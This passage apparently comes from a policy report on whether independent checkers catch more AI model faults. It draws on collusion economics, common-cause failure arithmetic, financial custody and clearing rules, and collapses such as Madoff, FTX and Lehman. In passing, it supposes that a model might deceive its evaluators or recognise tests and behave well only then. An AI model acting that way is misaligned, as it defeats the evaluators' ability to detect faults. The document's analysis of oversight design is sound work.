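The advantage of separation depends on the assumptions. If every bribe lost the same share of its value, separating the agencies would make no difference. Hiriart and colleagues also rule out deals between the two agencies, and in their main version each agency expects the other to be honest. If the company can bribe the investigator too, the investigator also needs a reward for honesty, which reduces the saving.

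Canada separated these functions in aviation. Its Department of Transport used to set safety standards, run airports and air traffic control, and investigate crashes, some of which might have involved its own mistakes. Concern about the department's independence led the government to create the Canadian Aviation Safety Board. Hiriart and colleagues use the reform to illustrate their model and do not measure whether it improved safety. An AI equivalent would have one body test models before release and another investigate incidents afterwards, with access to the testers' records.

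Adding a second agency also takes staff and money, and the company has to deal with both agencies. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that two regulators leave a company less profit from its private information than one would, but also make the outcome less efficient. Laffont and Meleu (2001), in *Separation of powers and development*, argue that conditions in developing countries make separation most valuable there, but also more expensive to introduce.

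Having companies check one another doesn't always help either. Laffont and Meleu (1997) study two agents who supervise each other and find that the owner may be worse off when the agents know more about each other. A third party may be a better supervisor. Some proposals would have AI developers review one another's models. Rivals have the expertise, but each could go easy on the other, expecting the same in return.

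### Why integration may find more faults

The opposing theory begins with the limits of contracts between separate companies. Williamson (1971), in *The Vertical Integration of Production*, considers a buyer and supplier of a complex product that they must often redesign. Their contract cannot cover every future problem. When something unexpected happens, each may interpret the contract to its own advantage, and the buyer may put off useful changes to avoid bargaining again. If one company does both jobs, a manager can decide what to do.

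AI testing has the same difficulty. A contract might specify testing whether a model will help with cyberattacks, and the testers might then notice that the model has started to deceive them. An outside evaluator may need the developer's permission to investigate the deception, while an internal team may need only its manager's approval.

Williamson argues that a company can also measure its own performance more precisely than a customer can, because it has the authority to demand data and can get it easily. An outsider may be able to monitor a supplier's work but has no say over the supplier's staff or budgets, and the supplier must agree to any remedy. For example, an evaluator can recommend that a developer delay a model but cannot assign the developer's engineers to fix the problem.

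Businesses may also share information more honestly when they belong to the same company. A business that collects information for another can filter or distort it to its own advantage, and the recipient may find this hard to prove. Common ownership reduces the motive to do so. Arrow (1975), in *Vertical Integration and Communication*, emphasises a related reason to integrate, which is that a buyer who is unsure how much of an input will be available needs information from its suppliers. A developer that makes its own chips, for example, learns early if they will be late. Arrow also finds that integration for this purpose tends to weaken competition, even in a market that starts out competitive. Outsiders would then have fewer alternative suppliers.

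Williamson and Tirole may both be right, because integration can improve communication between the layers while worsening it between the company and the public. A chip division and a model division with the same owner have less reason to deceive each other, but they also share a reason to conceal a failure from anyone who might penalise the company.

Integration can reduce what the owner learns about the business. Hart and Tirole (1990) point out that when one company absorbs another, trading in the absorbed company's shares declines or stops, which removes some information about how well the business is doing. Anthropic has had a share price since its stock-market listing in November 2026, whereas Google's AI laboratory has none of its own. Investors have a reason to ask about any problem that could become expensive, though they don't necessarily look for safety problems.

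Williamson acknowledges that existing companies might be too integrated for society's good, and his paper leaves out the ways in which internal organisation fails. He also thinks people see market transactions as more objective than a bureaucracy's decisions.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) theoretically analyzes a merger between an AI developer and a customer that adapts the developer's model for users. The merger removes the fee between them but ties the customer to one model. Consumers and the companies gain if the customer learns a great deal from using that model, and may lose if it learns little. These gains come from prices and better adaptation, so they do not show whether a merged company would find more faults.

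Separate checkers may also each assume that another is doing the work, a weakness that the collusion models leave out. A cloud provider may leave safety to the evaluators, who may expect the developer to have run the basic tests. Spending money on another check also looks wasteful if someone else's will probably catch the fault. A single company can at least make one person responsible for the checks.

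### When several checks miss the same fault

The value of extra checks depends on how often they miss the same faults. Suppose a developer, an outside evaluator and a business customer each check a model, and each misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

But one cause may defeat every check, which engineers call a common-cause failure. All three checkers might use the same flawed test, or the model might recognise that it is being tested and behave well each time. Reliability engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model:

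chance that all checks miss ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Here *q* is the share of faults that each check misses, *n* is the number of checks, and β is the share of those misses that come from a cause common to all the checks. The term βq is the chance that every check misses a fault because of the common cause. The rest is the chance that they all miss it for separate reasons.

If a quarter of misses have a common cause, the chance that all three checks miss a fault is 0.25 × 0.2 + (0.75 × 0.2)³, or about 5.3%, more than six times the chance for three independent checks. A fourth check would reduce it only to about 5.05%, and no number of further checks could bring it below 5%. Two independent checks would both miss only 4% of faults. If common causes accounted for a tenth of misses instead of a quarter, the chance that all three checks miss a fault would fall to about 2.6%.

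Separate ownership helps catch more failures only if it removes a cause that would make several checks fail together. Three outside evaluators who all rely on the same logs from the developer may miss the same faults. Two teams in one company may use different methods, but a single executive could cut both their budgets. Independence is also easy to overestimate. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested programs written by separate teams and rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

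Three checkers can catch fewer faults than one if they rely on each other and become careless. If each misses 60% of faults, together they miss 21.6%, even when their misses are independent. One careful checker who misses 20% would do slightly better. The beta-factor model is also a simplification, since it assumes that a cause of failure defeats either every check or only one. In practice, a flaw might mislead two of the three checkers.

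### Seeing a fault and reporting it

These calculations count a fault as caught if anyone sees it. For a warning to reach people outside the company, someone must also report it:

faults reported = share detected × share of those reported

The next figures are also illustrative, and "reported" means disclosed to someone outside the developer who can act.

| Checker | Faults detected | Share of those reported | All faults reported |
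|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Outsider | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Outsider with inside access | 80% | 90% | 72% |

The ordinary outsider misses half the faults but still reports slightly more than the insider, who withholds half of what it finds. An outsider with inside access, such as an embedded evaluator, reports many more faults than either, as long as it remains almost as willing to report them.

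Small changes can reverse the order of the first two rows. The insider would overtake the ordinary outsider if legal protection for whistleblowers raised the insider's reporting rate from 50% to 53%. The same would happen if the developer restricted the outsider's access and the outsider's detection rate fell from 50% to 47%. The insider would have to report 80% of what it found to match the outsider with inside access.

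Inside access may also weaken independence. Tirole's argument suggests that evaluators who spend years beside a developer's staff will become more reluctant to report on them. The embedded outsider would report fewer faults than the outsider with less access if its reporting rate fell from 90% to 59%, and fewer than the insider if the rate fell below about 56%.

A developer could also keep its internal team and add an ordinary outsider. If the two worked independently, together they would report about 71% of faults, almost as many as the outsider with inside access. But if the outsider would have reported every fault the internal team did, the total would stay at the outsider's 47.5%.

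Integration looks better if the aim is to repair faults. Suppose the company quietly corrects half of the faults that its insider finds but does not disclose. Then 67.5% of all faults are reported or repaired, far more than the ordinary outsider reports. For the people who use that model, a quiet repair may be as good as a public one. But other developers whose models have the same fault learn nothing from it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the repair worked.

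### What the models assume and what nobody has measured

In most collusion models, the owner designs rewards so that nobody hides anything, and the models compare what that honesty costs under different arrangements. They do not predict how many failures a company will miss. Separating functions catches more failures only if real owners and regulators, who have limited budgets, secure more honest reporting when it costs less.

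They also assume that evidence is clear. In the version Laffont describes, a supervisor can hide proof but cannot invent it, and the agent knows when the supervisor has found something. The owner also knows how the supervisor and agent would bargain. Evidence from AI tests is often less clear. Two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model deceived them or made a mistake, so an evaluator under pressure can choose the milder interpretation without hiding any data.

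The assumption that external auditors never collude is especially optimistic. A developer that chooses and pays its evaluators can stop hiring the critical ones, so outsiders may also have a reason to keep quiet. Tirole drew on studies of French public organisations in which foremen protected their workers from managers, but described much of the evidence for the theory as casual observation.

Nobody has measured the quantities that would determine whether separating functions catches more failures in AI. These include what share of faults insiders and outsiders each detect under comparable conditions, how often both miss faults for the same reason, and what a developer gains when a checker keeps quiet. Researchers could estimate detection rates by planting known faults in a model and giving inside and outside teams the same time to search, but the results might not apply to faults that nobody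 has thought of.

Reporting rates are harder to estimate because a fault that someone finds and conceals usually leaves no public record. Court cases, leaks and whistleblowers reveal some concealed faults, but those faults are unlikely to be typical.

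## How financial rules separate custody and prime brokerage

An investment manager who also holds clients' assets can steal them and send out statements that hide the theft. Regulators guard against this by requiring someone else to have a record of the assets and, often, to report anything missing. The main US, EU and UK rules do this in different ways, but they generally let the manager and the custodian have the same owner.

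### The US custody rule for investment advisers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment advisers and brokers, adopted its first custody rule in 1962. The rule was meant to protect clients' assets from an adviser's unlawful activities or financial trouble, according to *Regulation of Custodial Practices Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940*, a history of the rule by the law firm Proskauer.

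The current version, rule 206(4)-2, treats it as fraudulent for a registered adviser to have custody of clients' funds or securities unless the adviser meets certain conditions. Under the first condition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a "qualified custodian", usually a bank or broker, must keep the assets in a separate account for each client or in accounts that contain only clients' assets. The SEC added this condition in 2003. According to Chapman, another law firm, an adviser that doesn't hold the assets itself still has custody if it has authority to obtain them or if a related company holds them in connection with the adviser's services.

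The adviser must also have good reason to believe that the custodian sends a statement directly to each client at least once a quarter. The client can compare this statement with what the adviser has reported, so an adviser who invented a profit would need the custodian to report the same false figure.

Once a year, an independent accountant checks that the assets exist. The accountant chooses the date, gives no warning and varies the timing from year to year. If the accountant finds a material discrepancy, it must tell the SEC within one business day. If the accountant resigns or the adviser dismisses it, the accountant must file a statement within four business days describing any problems with the examination that contributed to the departure. The adviser still selects and pays the accountant, but cannot secretly replace one for raising problems. Hedge funds usually send investors audited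 accounts every year instead.

The SEC added a further safeguard in 2009, after the fraud of Bernard Madoff, whose own firm claimed to hold his clients' securities. When the custodian is the adviser or a related company, an independent accountant must give an opinion each year on whether the custodian's internal controls are well designed and work in practice. The accountant must also verify that the custodian's records match those of a custodian outside the group, and must be one that the US audit regulator inspects regularly.

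The rule reduces outside checking for advisers who separate their staff from the custodian's. An adviser that has custody only because a related company is the custodian can skip the surprise examination if the two are "operationally independent". To qualify, the advisory staff must have no access to the assets, hold no position at the custodian and work in different premises. They must also have different supervisors from the custodian's staff, and the adviser's creditors must have no claim on the assets. The group still needs the report on internal controls.

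These conditions help only if people follow them. Reinhart's *SEC Alert Highlights Common Deficiencies in Compliance with the Custody Rules* summarises common failures that SEC examiners reported in 2013. Some advisers had not realised that they had custody, and some "surprise" examinations took place at the same time every year.

### The US customer protection rule for brokers

A prime broker lends money against its clients' assets and uses some of those assets to finance the loans, so it cannot just hold them in safekeeping. The SEC's rule 15c3-3 limits this use. The agency adopted the rule after a wave of brokerage failures in the late 1960s. Its *Broker-Dealers; Maintenance of Certain Basic Reserves* (1972) requires brokers to keep certain customer securities in their possession or control and to set aside a reserve of cash.

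The first requirement covers both securities that a customer has fully paid for and "excess margin securities". When a customer has borrowed to buy securities, the excess is their value above 140% of the debt. The broker may reuse securities up to that limit, for example by lending them to another firm or pledging them for a loan, but must keep the excess free of anyone else's claims. Chan Robles' *17 C.F.R. Part 403* reproduces the same definition of excess margin securities in a parallel rule for government securities brokers.

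Suppose a customer owns shares worth $200,000 and owes the broker $100,000. The broker may reuse $140,000 worth and must keep the other $60,000 worth for the customer. The limit moves with the share price and the debt:

| Value of shares | Customer's debt | Most the broker may reuse | Least the broker must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| $150,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 | $10,000 |
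| $200,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | $130,000 |
| $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |

The reserve account protects the customer against a gap left by the 140% limit. In the first row, the customer's account is worth $100,000 after the debt, but the broker has kept only $60,000 of shares. If the broker lent out the other $140,000 of shares for $140,000 in cash, it would raise $40,000 more than it had lent the customer. It would have to deposit that $40,000 in a special bank account for the exclusive benefit of customers. The real calculation combines all customers' balances and makes some small adjustments.

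Brokers have traditionally made this calculation once a week, so customers' cash could stay outside the reserve for several days. The SEC's *Daily Computation of Customer and Broker-Dealer Reserve Requirements* shortened that delay for large firms. Since 30 June 2026, brokers with average total credits of at least $500 million have had to calculate the reserve every day, according to CertFuel's *Customer Protection*. Credits are roughly what a broker owes its customers, including cash it has raised with their securities.

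Another SEC rule makes brokers count their securities every quarter and compare the result with their records. The count must be done or supervised by people who don't normally look after the securities or keep the records. These people still work for the same company, under the same chief executive. The separation can work because someone from another department is able to count share certificates.

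### The EU rule for funds' depositaries

A 2011 EU directive governs managers of alternative investment funds, such as hedge funds and private equity funds. Article 21 requires each fund to have a single depositary. Like an ordinary custodian, the depositary safeguards the fund's assets, but it also monitors the fund's cash and checks that the manager values the fund and issues its units properly. It must carry out the manager's instructions unless they conflict with the law or the fund's own rules. It can therefore refuse to make an improper payment, whereas a US accountant on a surprise visit might find one months after it was made.

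The fund's manager may not be its depositary. A prime broker that lends to the fund or trades with it may be the depositary only if it separates its depositary functions "functionally and hierarchically" from its prime brokerage. It must also properly identify, manage and monitor potential conflicts of interest, and disclose them to the fund's investors.

The conflict is sharpest when a fund gets into financial trouble. As a lender, the prime broker wants to seize collateral before its value falls, but as depositary it should protect the fund's assets and question any claim on them, including its own.

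Article 15 of the directive also requires a fund manager to keep its risk managers functionally and hierarchically separate from the people who make its investments. Under the EU's detailed rules, this means that risk managers may not report to the heads of the business units they monitor or do those units' work. Their pay must depend on how well they manage risk, not on the units' results. Applied to an AI developer, this test would bar anyone responsible for a model's launch from supervising the safety team or setting its bonuses.

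A depositary may also delegate safekeeping to the fund's prime broker, under conditions that include the same separation. The depositary must know about the fund's contract with the prime broker, which must state whether the broker may reuse the fund's assets. The EU's detailed rules, which Better Regulation (2020) reproduces, require segregated accounts and accurate records. The depositary must compare its own records with those of any firm holding assets for it "as often as necessary". Prime brokers send the depositary a daily statement.

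Article 21 also makes the depositary liable if it, or a firm working for it, loses a security held in custody. The depositary must replace the security or pay its value without undue delay. It is exempt only in narrow circumstances, such as when the loss results from an external event that it could not reasonably have prevented. The depositary therefore has a financial reason to choose and check its prime brokers carefully, even if its parent company would prefer that it didn't.

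### The UK client-asset rules

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets out its rules for looking after clients' property in its Client Assets Sourcebook. Investment firms must keep clients' securities separate from their own and hold clients' money in trust, out of reach of their ordinary creditors. Every business day, they compare their client-money records with the amounts held and cover any shortfall from their own funds. An outside auditor reports to the FCA each year on how well each firm has followed the rules.

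One FCA rule deals directly with integrated groups by barring a firm from placing more than 20% of its clients' money with banks in its own group. The FCA chose to limit how much client money one group's failure could trap rather than ban such deposits.

UK rules require prime brokers to give each client a daily statement of the assets they hold for it, its borrowing and the collateral they have reused. The rules have no equivalent of the American 140% limit, so the client and prime broker decide by contract how much the broker may reuse. The broker must summarise those terms and the main risks in an annex. A hedge fund therefore gets more information than the US rule requires, but may have agreed to take more risk. That risk became important when Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008.

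Firms must also keep a "resolution pack" of documents so that, if they fail, an administrator can find out where the clients' assets are, who else holds them and which staff to ask. The firm must be able to retrieve most of the pack within 48 hours. AI developers could prepare a similar pack listing the models in use, where copies are stored and who can switch them off.

### The dispute over combined exchanges

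US futures markets traditionally divide the work among several firms. An exchange matches buyers with sellers. A clearinghouse then stands between the two and pays if one of them defaults. Most customers reach both through a broker, formally a futures commission merchant, which holds their money and guarantees their debts to the clearinghouse with its own funds. The broker loses money if a customer cannot pay, so it has a reason to refuse trades that the exchange would welcome.

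In December 2021, the US arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX asked the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, to let customers trade with borrowed money without going through a broker. FTX's subsidiary LedgerX already cleared customers' trades directly, but customers had to put up the full amount they could lose. The CFTC invited comments in March 2022 on the plan, which would replace the broker's judgement with software (CFTC, 2022). Public Citizen (2022), a consumer group, described a system that would recalculate each customer's required deposit every 30 seconds and automatically close the positions of anyone who fell short.

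FTX US Derivatives' *Permissibility and Benefits of Direct Clearing Model under the Commodity Exchange Act* (2022) argued that the law allowed direct clearing. There was also a real safety argument for the plan, since losses have less time to grow if the clearinghouse checks them twice a minute. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, supported FTX because approval would bring some offshore trading under supervision. According to ICLE, about 96% of global trading in crypto derivatives took place outside the US, much of it on similar platforms that were largely unregulated.

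The FIA, the futures industry's trade association, complained of significant open questions and "a lack of critical public information". It had a commercial reason to object, because many of its members were the brokers that FTX proposed to bypass. FTX's application ended when the company collapsed. According to the CFTC's *LedgerX Withdraws Clearing Application* (2022), LedgerX withdrew it on 11 November 2022, before the agency had approved anything.

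Other companies also wanted to combine these functions. In June 2023, staff at the CFTC (2023) asked for comments on exchanges and clearinghouses whose owners also own a broker or trading firm. Commissioner Goldsmith Romero asked, "Can one hand really watch the other?" and objected that the request left out crypto platforms (*Statement of CFTC Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero on Request for Comment*). Commissioner Pham emphasised the agency's commitment to competition and liquidity (the ease with which people can buy and sell) (*Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham Regarding Request for Comment*, 2023).

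Commenters disagreed widely about common ownership. *Comments to CFTC On Affiliation*, written by Slocum for Public Citizen, argued that no safeguard could mitigate the conflicts and called for a ban. According to findknowdo's *Trade Groups Comment on Affiliations between Markets and Intermediaries*, the FIA worried about collapsing a system with "inherent checks and balances". Several exchange operators wanted the CFTC to keep to general principles. But all six commenters who addressed the question, including three exchange companies, agreed that an exchange should not be the main financial examiner of a broker in its own group.

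### What the CFTC proposed in 2026

The CFTC's *Conflicts and Affiliations*, published on 30 July 2026, would allow most forms of common ownership but require functional separation. By the agency's count, about eight of the 27 US futures exchanges had a market maker in the same corporate group, and about five of 24 clearinghouses had a clearing member in the same group. A market maker continually offers to buy and sell so that others can trade when they want to. Exchanges that run prediction markets, where people bet on events, told the agency that they needed an affiliated market maker to get new markets started.

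Some of these companies had already introduced safeguards voluntarily. The CFTC praised these safeguards but pointed out that they differed from company to company, that a company could weaken or abandon them, and that the public would struggle to compare or verify them. AI developers' own safety commitments have the same weaknesses when no law requires them.

The proposal would prohibit a trading firm in the exchange's group from trading on that exchange for its own account, unless the firm is a market maker. The exchange would have to fill an affiliated market maker's orders last at each price. Anyone with the trading records could check this from the sequence of trades, so the rule wouldn't depend on the exchange's good intentions. An independent organisation would monitor the exchange's conflict-of-interest procedures and certify each year that the exchange was following them. Customers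 would see a notice about the affiliate before entering their first order in each session.

At least 35% of an exchange's directors would have to be independent of it. A committee of only these directors would oversee the exchange's regulatory work, including the budget and the hiring, firing and pay of regulatory staff. This resembles the managerial and financial independence that engineers seek when one team checks another's software, though the committee would still be part of the company.

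The CFTC also considered an exchange that supervises its affiliate's competitors. CME, the largest US futures exchange company, examines the finances of brokers that clear through it. In October 2024 it received approval for a broker that it owns jointly with another firm. CME handed that broker's examination to the National Futures Association (NFA), an industry body that runs no market and owns no broker, but continued to examine the broker's rivals. Under the proposal, any broker could choose the NFA as its examiner if it gave at least six months' notice. As Davis Polk's *Vertical integrity* (2026) explains, the broker would then have to stay with the NFA for at least three examination cycles, which would make it harder to shop for a lenient examiner. Google, Amazon and SpaceX are in a position similar to CME's when they supply computing power to developers whose models compete with their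 own.

The agency has left room to change the proposal. Davis Polk counts 77 questions in it, including some about whether an outright ban would be better. The comment period ended on 5 October 2026.

### Custody and crypto rules in late 2026

The SEC (2023) proposed replacing its custody rule with a renumbered version that would have covered more kinds of assets, including crypto. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Counsel Stack, a legal database, still listed the old rule, 206(4)-2, in May 2026.

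In October 2026 the CFTC sought views on a framework for retail crypto trading with borrowed money, relying on powers it already had "in the absence of legislation", according to Law360's *CFTC Floats Framework For Crypto Cos. Offering Leverage*. The framework would include rules on custody and on the deposits customers must make. Morgan Lewis' *CFTC Charts Federal Path for Retail Crypto Transactions and Cryptoasset Markets* (2026) explains that it would leave some genuine spot trades, in which a customer simply buys the asset, outside federal supervision. Joining would be voluntary, according to Adejumo's *CFTC makes its biggest move yet to bring offshore crypto trading back* (2026). A company that wanted to keep every function in-house, with few outside checks, might therefore stay out.

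The CFTC took up direct clearing again on 3 December 2026, when it proposed new requirements for clearinghouses that deal directly with customers, according to CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026). Cryptured's *CFTC proposes rules for direct retail derivatives clearing* (2026) reports that retail customers' trades would have to be fully funded. A clearinghouse could then do without the broker's guarantee because customers would already have paid in the most they could lose. FTX had asked to remove the broker while letting customers trade with borrowed money, which is when the guarantee matters most.

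### What information barriers can do

Several of these rules depend on information barriers, which stop one part of a company from passing confidential information to another. For example, a bank advising on a secret takeover must not let its traders buy the target's shares first. Since the 1980s, US law has required brokers to have written procedures against this kind of misuse.

The CFTC's July proposal describes a strong barrier between an exchange and its affiliate. The two would have separate computer systems for trading and surveillance, and the exchange would watch for unauthorised access. They would work in separate offices with physical barriers between them. They could share staff for administrative tasks such as payroll, and technicians who protect the systems, but nobody else. The exchange could give the affiliate confidential information only if it gave everyone in the market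 the same information, or if the information concerned just the affiliate and its customers.

An information barrier prevents favouritism only when the favour depends on the information it blocks. An exchange can, for example, overlook a sister company's late payment without any confidential information. The exchange operator ICE supported information barriers but warned the CFTC that barriers alone "will not mitigate the conflicts of interest" when an exchange supervises its own affiliate.

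Information barriers would create an additional problem in AI. The US competition agency's staff found that cloud companies can learn a great deal about their partners' models and how they were tested. A barrier could stop a cloud company's model builders from copying that work, but it would also prevent them from seeing signs of danger, even though they may understand the work best. A barrier designed for safety would need an exception that let someone pass warnings to the developer's board or a regulator.

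### What each rule separates

Financial rules separate assets much more often than owners:

| Rule | Assets | Information | Staff | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US custody rule | Clients' from adviser's | Clients receive the custodian's own statements | Optional, in return for fewer outside checks | May be common |
| US customer protection rule | Customers' from broker's, with limited reuse | No barrier | No separation, except for counting in a companion rule | May be common |
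| EU Article 21 | Fund's from depositary's | Conflicts disclosed to investors | Depositary work from prime brokerage | May be common, but the manager cannot be the depositary |
| UK client-asset rules | Clients' from firm's, with reuse set by contract | Daily statements to prime brokerage clients | No general separation | May be common, with a 20% limit on client money at group banks |
| CFTC's 2026 proposal | Left to existing rules | Barriers between exchange and affiliates | Separate, apart from administration and system security | May be common, but affiliates may trade for themselves only as market makers |

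None of the rules in the table requires full structural separation, in which the two functions must belong to different owners. Custody law therefore offers only limited support for breaking up integrated AI companies. It does support the more modest idea that a group combining two functions should face more outside verification than companies that perform only one. Separation in finance also depends heavily on a regulator that can inspect and punish all the firms involved, so copying it without such a regulator would be less effective.

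### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Financial assets can be counted. If a fund's records show 10,000 shares in a company and its custodian's records show 9,000, there is an error or a theft, and an auditor can find it without understanding the fund's investment strategy. AI evaluators have no second set of records to check when assessing a model's safety, and a model that passes a thousand tests might still have a problem that another test would reveal.

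Some things around a model can be checked more like a financial asset. An inspector can count chips and compare electricity use with the computing a developer has declared. A digital fingerprint can show whether the model a developer released is exactly the one an evaluator tested. A regulator could also compare a developer's incident log with complaints customers sent elsewhere. Surprise inspections and regular reconciliation could work for all of these, but a model could still be dangerous even if every record matched.

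Custody also relies on a share having only one holder at a time. Once an independent custodian holds it, the manager cannot secretly sell it. A model, however, is a file that anyone with access can copy. A developer that deposited a model with a trusted third party could keep running other copies, and the third party would have no control over them. Control would have to apply to the computers that run the model, which is one reason cloud providers attract so much attention as possible checkpoints.

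A custodian's client has a legal claim to the assets and a strong reason to read the statements, but the people a dangerous AI model might harm usually have no account with the developer. An evaluator could report directly to the developer's business customers, as a custodian does to fund clients, but those customers mainly care whether the product works for them. Reports on wider dangers would naturally go to a public body with the staff to understand them.

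Under financial rules, customers can also often recover their losses after a failure. The depositary replaces the missing securities, or the broker's reserve account repays its customers. A developer can compensate people for some damage, such as a business's lost data, but it cannot retrieve instructions for a weapon once a model has given them out. An AI checkpoint therefore has to catch problems in advance, before a model's release, more often than a custodian does.

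Separating evaluators from AI developers would lose more useful knowledge than separating custodians from managers does. A custodian can protect shares without knowing why the manager bought them, but an outside evaluator works better knowing how the developer trained the model and where earlier versions went wrong. The closest match to a custodian would be someone who keeps test results and incident reports so that the developer cannot alter them later. That job requires less knowledge of the model than evaluation does and would be easier to give to an outsider.

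## Financial collapses with and without separation

When Bernard Madoff's firm, Lehman Brothers' London arm, the futures broker MF Global and the crypto exchange FTX collapsed between 2008 and 2022, their customers could not get back assets they had thought were safe. In each case, the same company or group held the assets and ran a business that could profit from using them. The investment firm Archegos failed in 2021 even though it dealt with several competing banks that each had money at stake and a reason to watch it.

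### Madoff's unverified trades

Madoff's clients had no outside custodian because his own firm claimed to hold their securities. In December 2008 he confessed to running a multi-billion-dollar Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors supposed profits with later investors' money.

The 477-page *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2009) examines why the agency missed the fraud. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) summarises the report for the Senate. Between 1992 and 2008 the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff. The most detailed listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". SEC examiners also found e-mails in which employees of another firm explained that Madoff could not be trading options as he claimed, because the exchanges did not handle enough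 of them and nobody could plausibly have been taking the other side privately.

The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations but never verified Madoff's trades with an independent party, although it came close several times. In 1992 its staff wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of US securities holdings, but got them from Madoff instead. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking an industry regulator for trading data, then decided the data would take too long to review. In another, an SEC official wrote to a financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades. It replied that his account had shown no activity in the period in question. The official did not follow up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.

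Two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one team that the other already had the information it wanted. Kotz found no evidence that personal or financial ties to the Madoff family had influenced the SEC's work. He described inexperienced teams that planned badly, looked mainly for a different offence and accepted implausible answers. This failure can therefore be explained without the secret deals in economists' models of collusion.

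Many private firms had no power to demand information, but they studied the same warning signs and decided not to invest. This protected their own money but did not stop the fraud. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, so its failed examinations helped him attract more money.

An independent custodian would have made the fraud much harder. But independent records already existed, and the SEC had the authority to ask for them. Separating the records from the manager would not have helped the SEC if its staff had still relied on what the manager gave them.

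### FTX and its regulated subsidiary

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, controlled both the offshore exchange, which held customers' crypto assets, and Alameda Research, a trading firm that traded in the same markets with large amounts of borrowed money. In the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Why Congress Needs to Act*, the record of a hearing on the collapse, a senator accused FTX of gambling with customers' funds, dealing with itself, and accepting products with little or no intrinsic value as collateral for loans. An independent custodian could have refused to hand customers' assets to Alameda, but FTX's customers did not have one.

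The hearing also covered LedgerX, the FTX subsidiary that had applied to clear leveraged trades without brokers. The CFTC had supervised LedgerX since 2017. More than 130 companies in the FTX group filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, according to the agency's chairman, but LedgerX did not. NBC New York reported his testimony that LedgerX customers' property remained secure and that the agency was in almost daily contact with the outside custodians that held its cash and digital assets.

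Markets Media's *CFTC Has Feet on the Ground at LedgerX* reports that the CFTC had required LedgerX to keep customers' assets separate, submit to monthly, quarterly and annual examinations, and hold a year's operating costs in a reserve that it could not pledge or invest. LedgerX also agreed to offer only fully collateralised contracts, according to Blockworks' *CFTC Commissioner*. FTX's application would have relaxed this last condition.

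LedgerX and the failed exchange had the same owner, so common ownership alone does not explain what happened to the exchange's customers. But LedgerX differed from the exchange in several ways. Outside custodians, frequent examinations and the ban on leverage may each have protected its customers, and it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered most. CFTC officials also gave their assurances in the first weeks after the collapse, and they had an interest in showing that their rules had worked.

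The CFTC's chairman said that the agency had met FTX ten times in 14 months, always about LedgerX's application. The agency did not supervise the group's offshore exchange, and its detailed knowledge of LedgerX did not reveal the danger there.

### Lehman's London arm

Lehman Brothers International (Europe) was a prime broker to hedge funds and reused the funds' securities where their contracts allowed. It went into administration, a UK insolvency procedure, on the morning of 15 September 2008.

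When Lehman reused a fund's shares by lending them out, the fund lost ownership of them and had only an unsecured claim on Lehman, which put it further back in the queue for repayment. The Independent reported estimates that hedge funds had up to $70 billion in Lehman's prime brokerage accounts and that Lehman had reused $22 billion of securities.

Lehman also held clients' cash. UK rules let it receive this money into its own bank accounts and move the right amount into separate client accounts once a day. It last calculated that amount on the Friday morning before the collapse. Orrick's *The Lehman Client Money Litigation* (2014) puts the total in the client accounts at about $2.16 billion, which was several billion dollars less than clients later claimed.

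The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (In Administration)* (2012) gives two main causes of the shortfall in client money, based on facts the courts assumed for the purposes of the case. Lehman failed to recognise "vast sums" as client money, so it never separated them from its own. It also deposited at least $1 billion of the money it did separate with another Lehman company, which failed too. The UK now reduces this risk by limiting such deposits to 20% of a firm's client money.

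Independent firms held many of the clients' securities, but the securities were still hard to return. According to PwC's *FAQs For Trust Property* (2009), Lehman dealt with about 97 custodians and settlement agents. They typically kept three kinds of account for Lehman, one for its own assets and two for clients'. These records could show what Lehman had deposited, but not necessarily which fund owned it. The administrators, who were partners at PwC, had to write to all the firms to locate the assets.

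The funds had trouble even finding out what had happened to their property. JD Supra's *Collateral Trapped is Collateral Damage* reports that in November 2008 the High Court dismissed an application by four US funds for more information about their securities. Nearly ten months after the collapse, almost all of the prime brokerage clients' assets were still trapped, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *Wrapping Up Lehman* (2009). The administrators had designed a plan to return them, but Gelber and Altman's *Back to the Drawing Board* (2009) describes further setbacks later that year.

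In 2012 the Supreme Court decided by three votes to two that clients could share in the pool of client money even if Lehman had never separated theirs. This helped those clients, but the clients whose money Lehman had correctly set aside had to share it with them.

The administration lasted 17 years and paid all creditors in full, according to Octus' *Lehman Brothers Europe Closes 17-Year Chapter as Court Ends Historic Administration*. The main harm was therefore the delay. A hedge fund that cannot sell its holdings during a financial crisis may go out of business long before it gets them back.

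### MF Global's control of its customers' accounts

MF Global was legally required to keep the money of its roughly 36,000 futures customers separate from its own, but its treasury staff could move money out of the customer accounts. Its chief executive, Jon Corzine, had built up a $6.3 billion position in European government debt. In the last week of October 2011, rating agencies downgraded the company, lenders demanded more collateral and customers began to leave.

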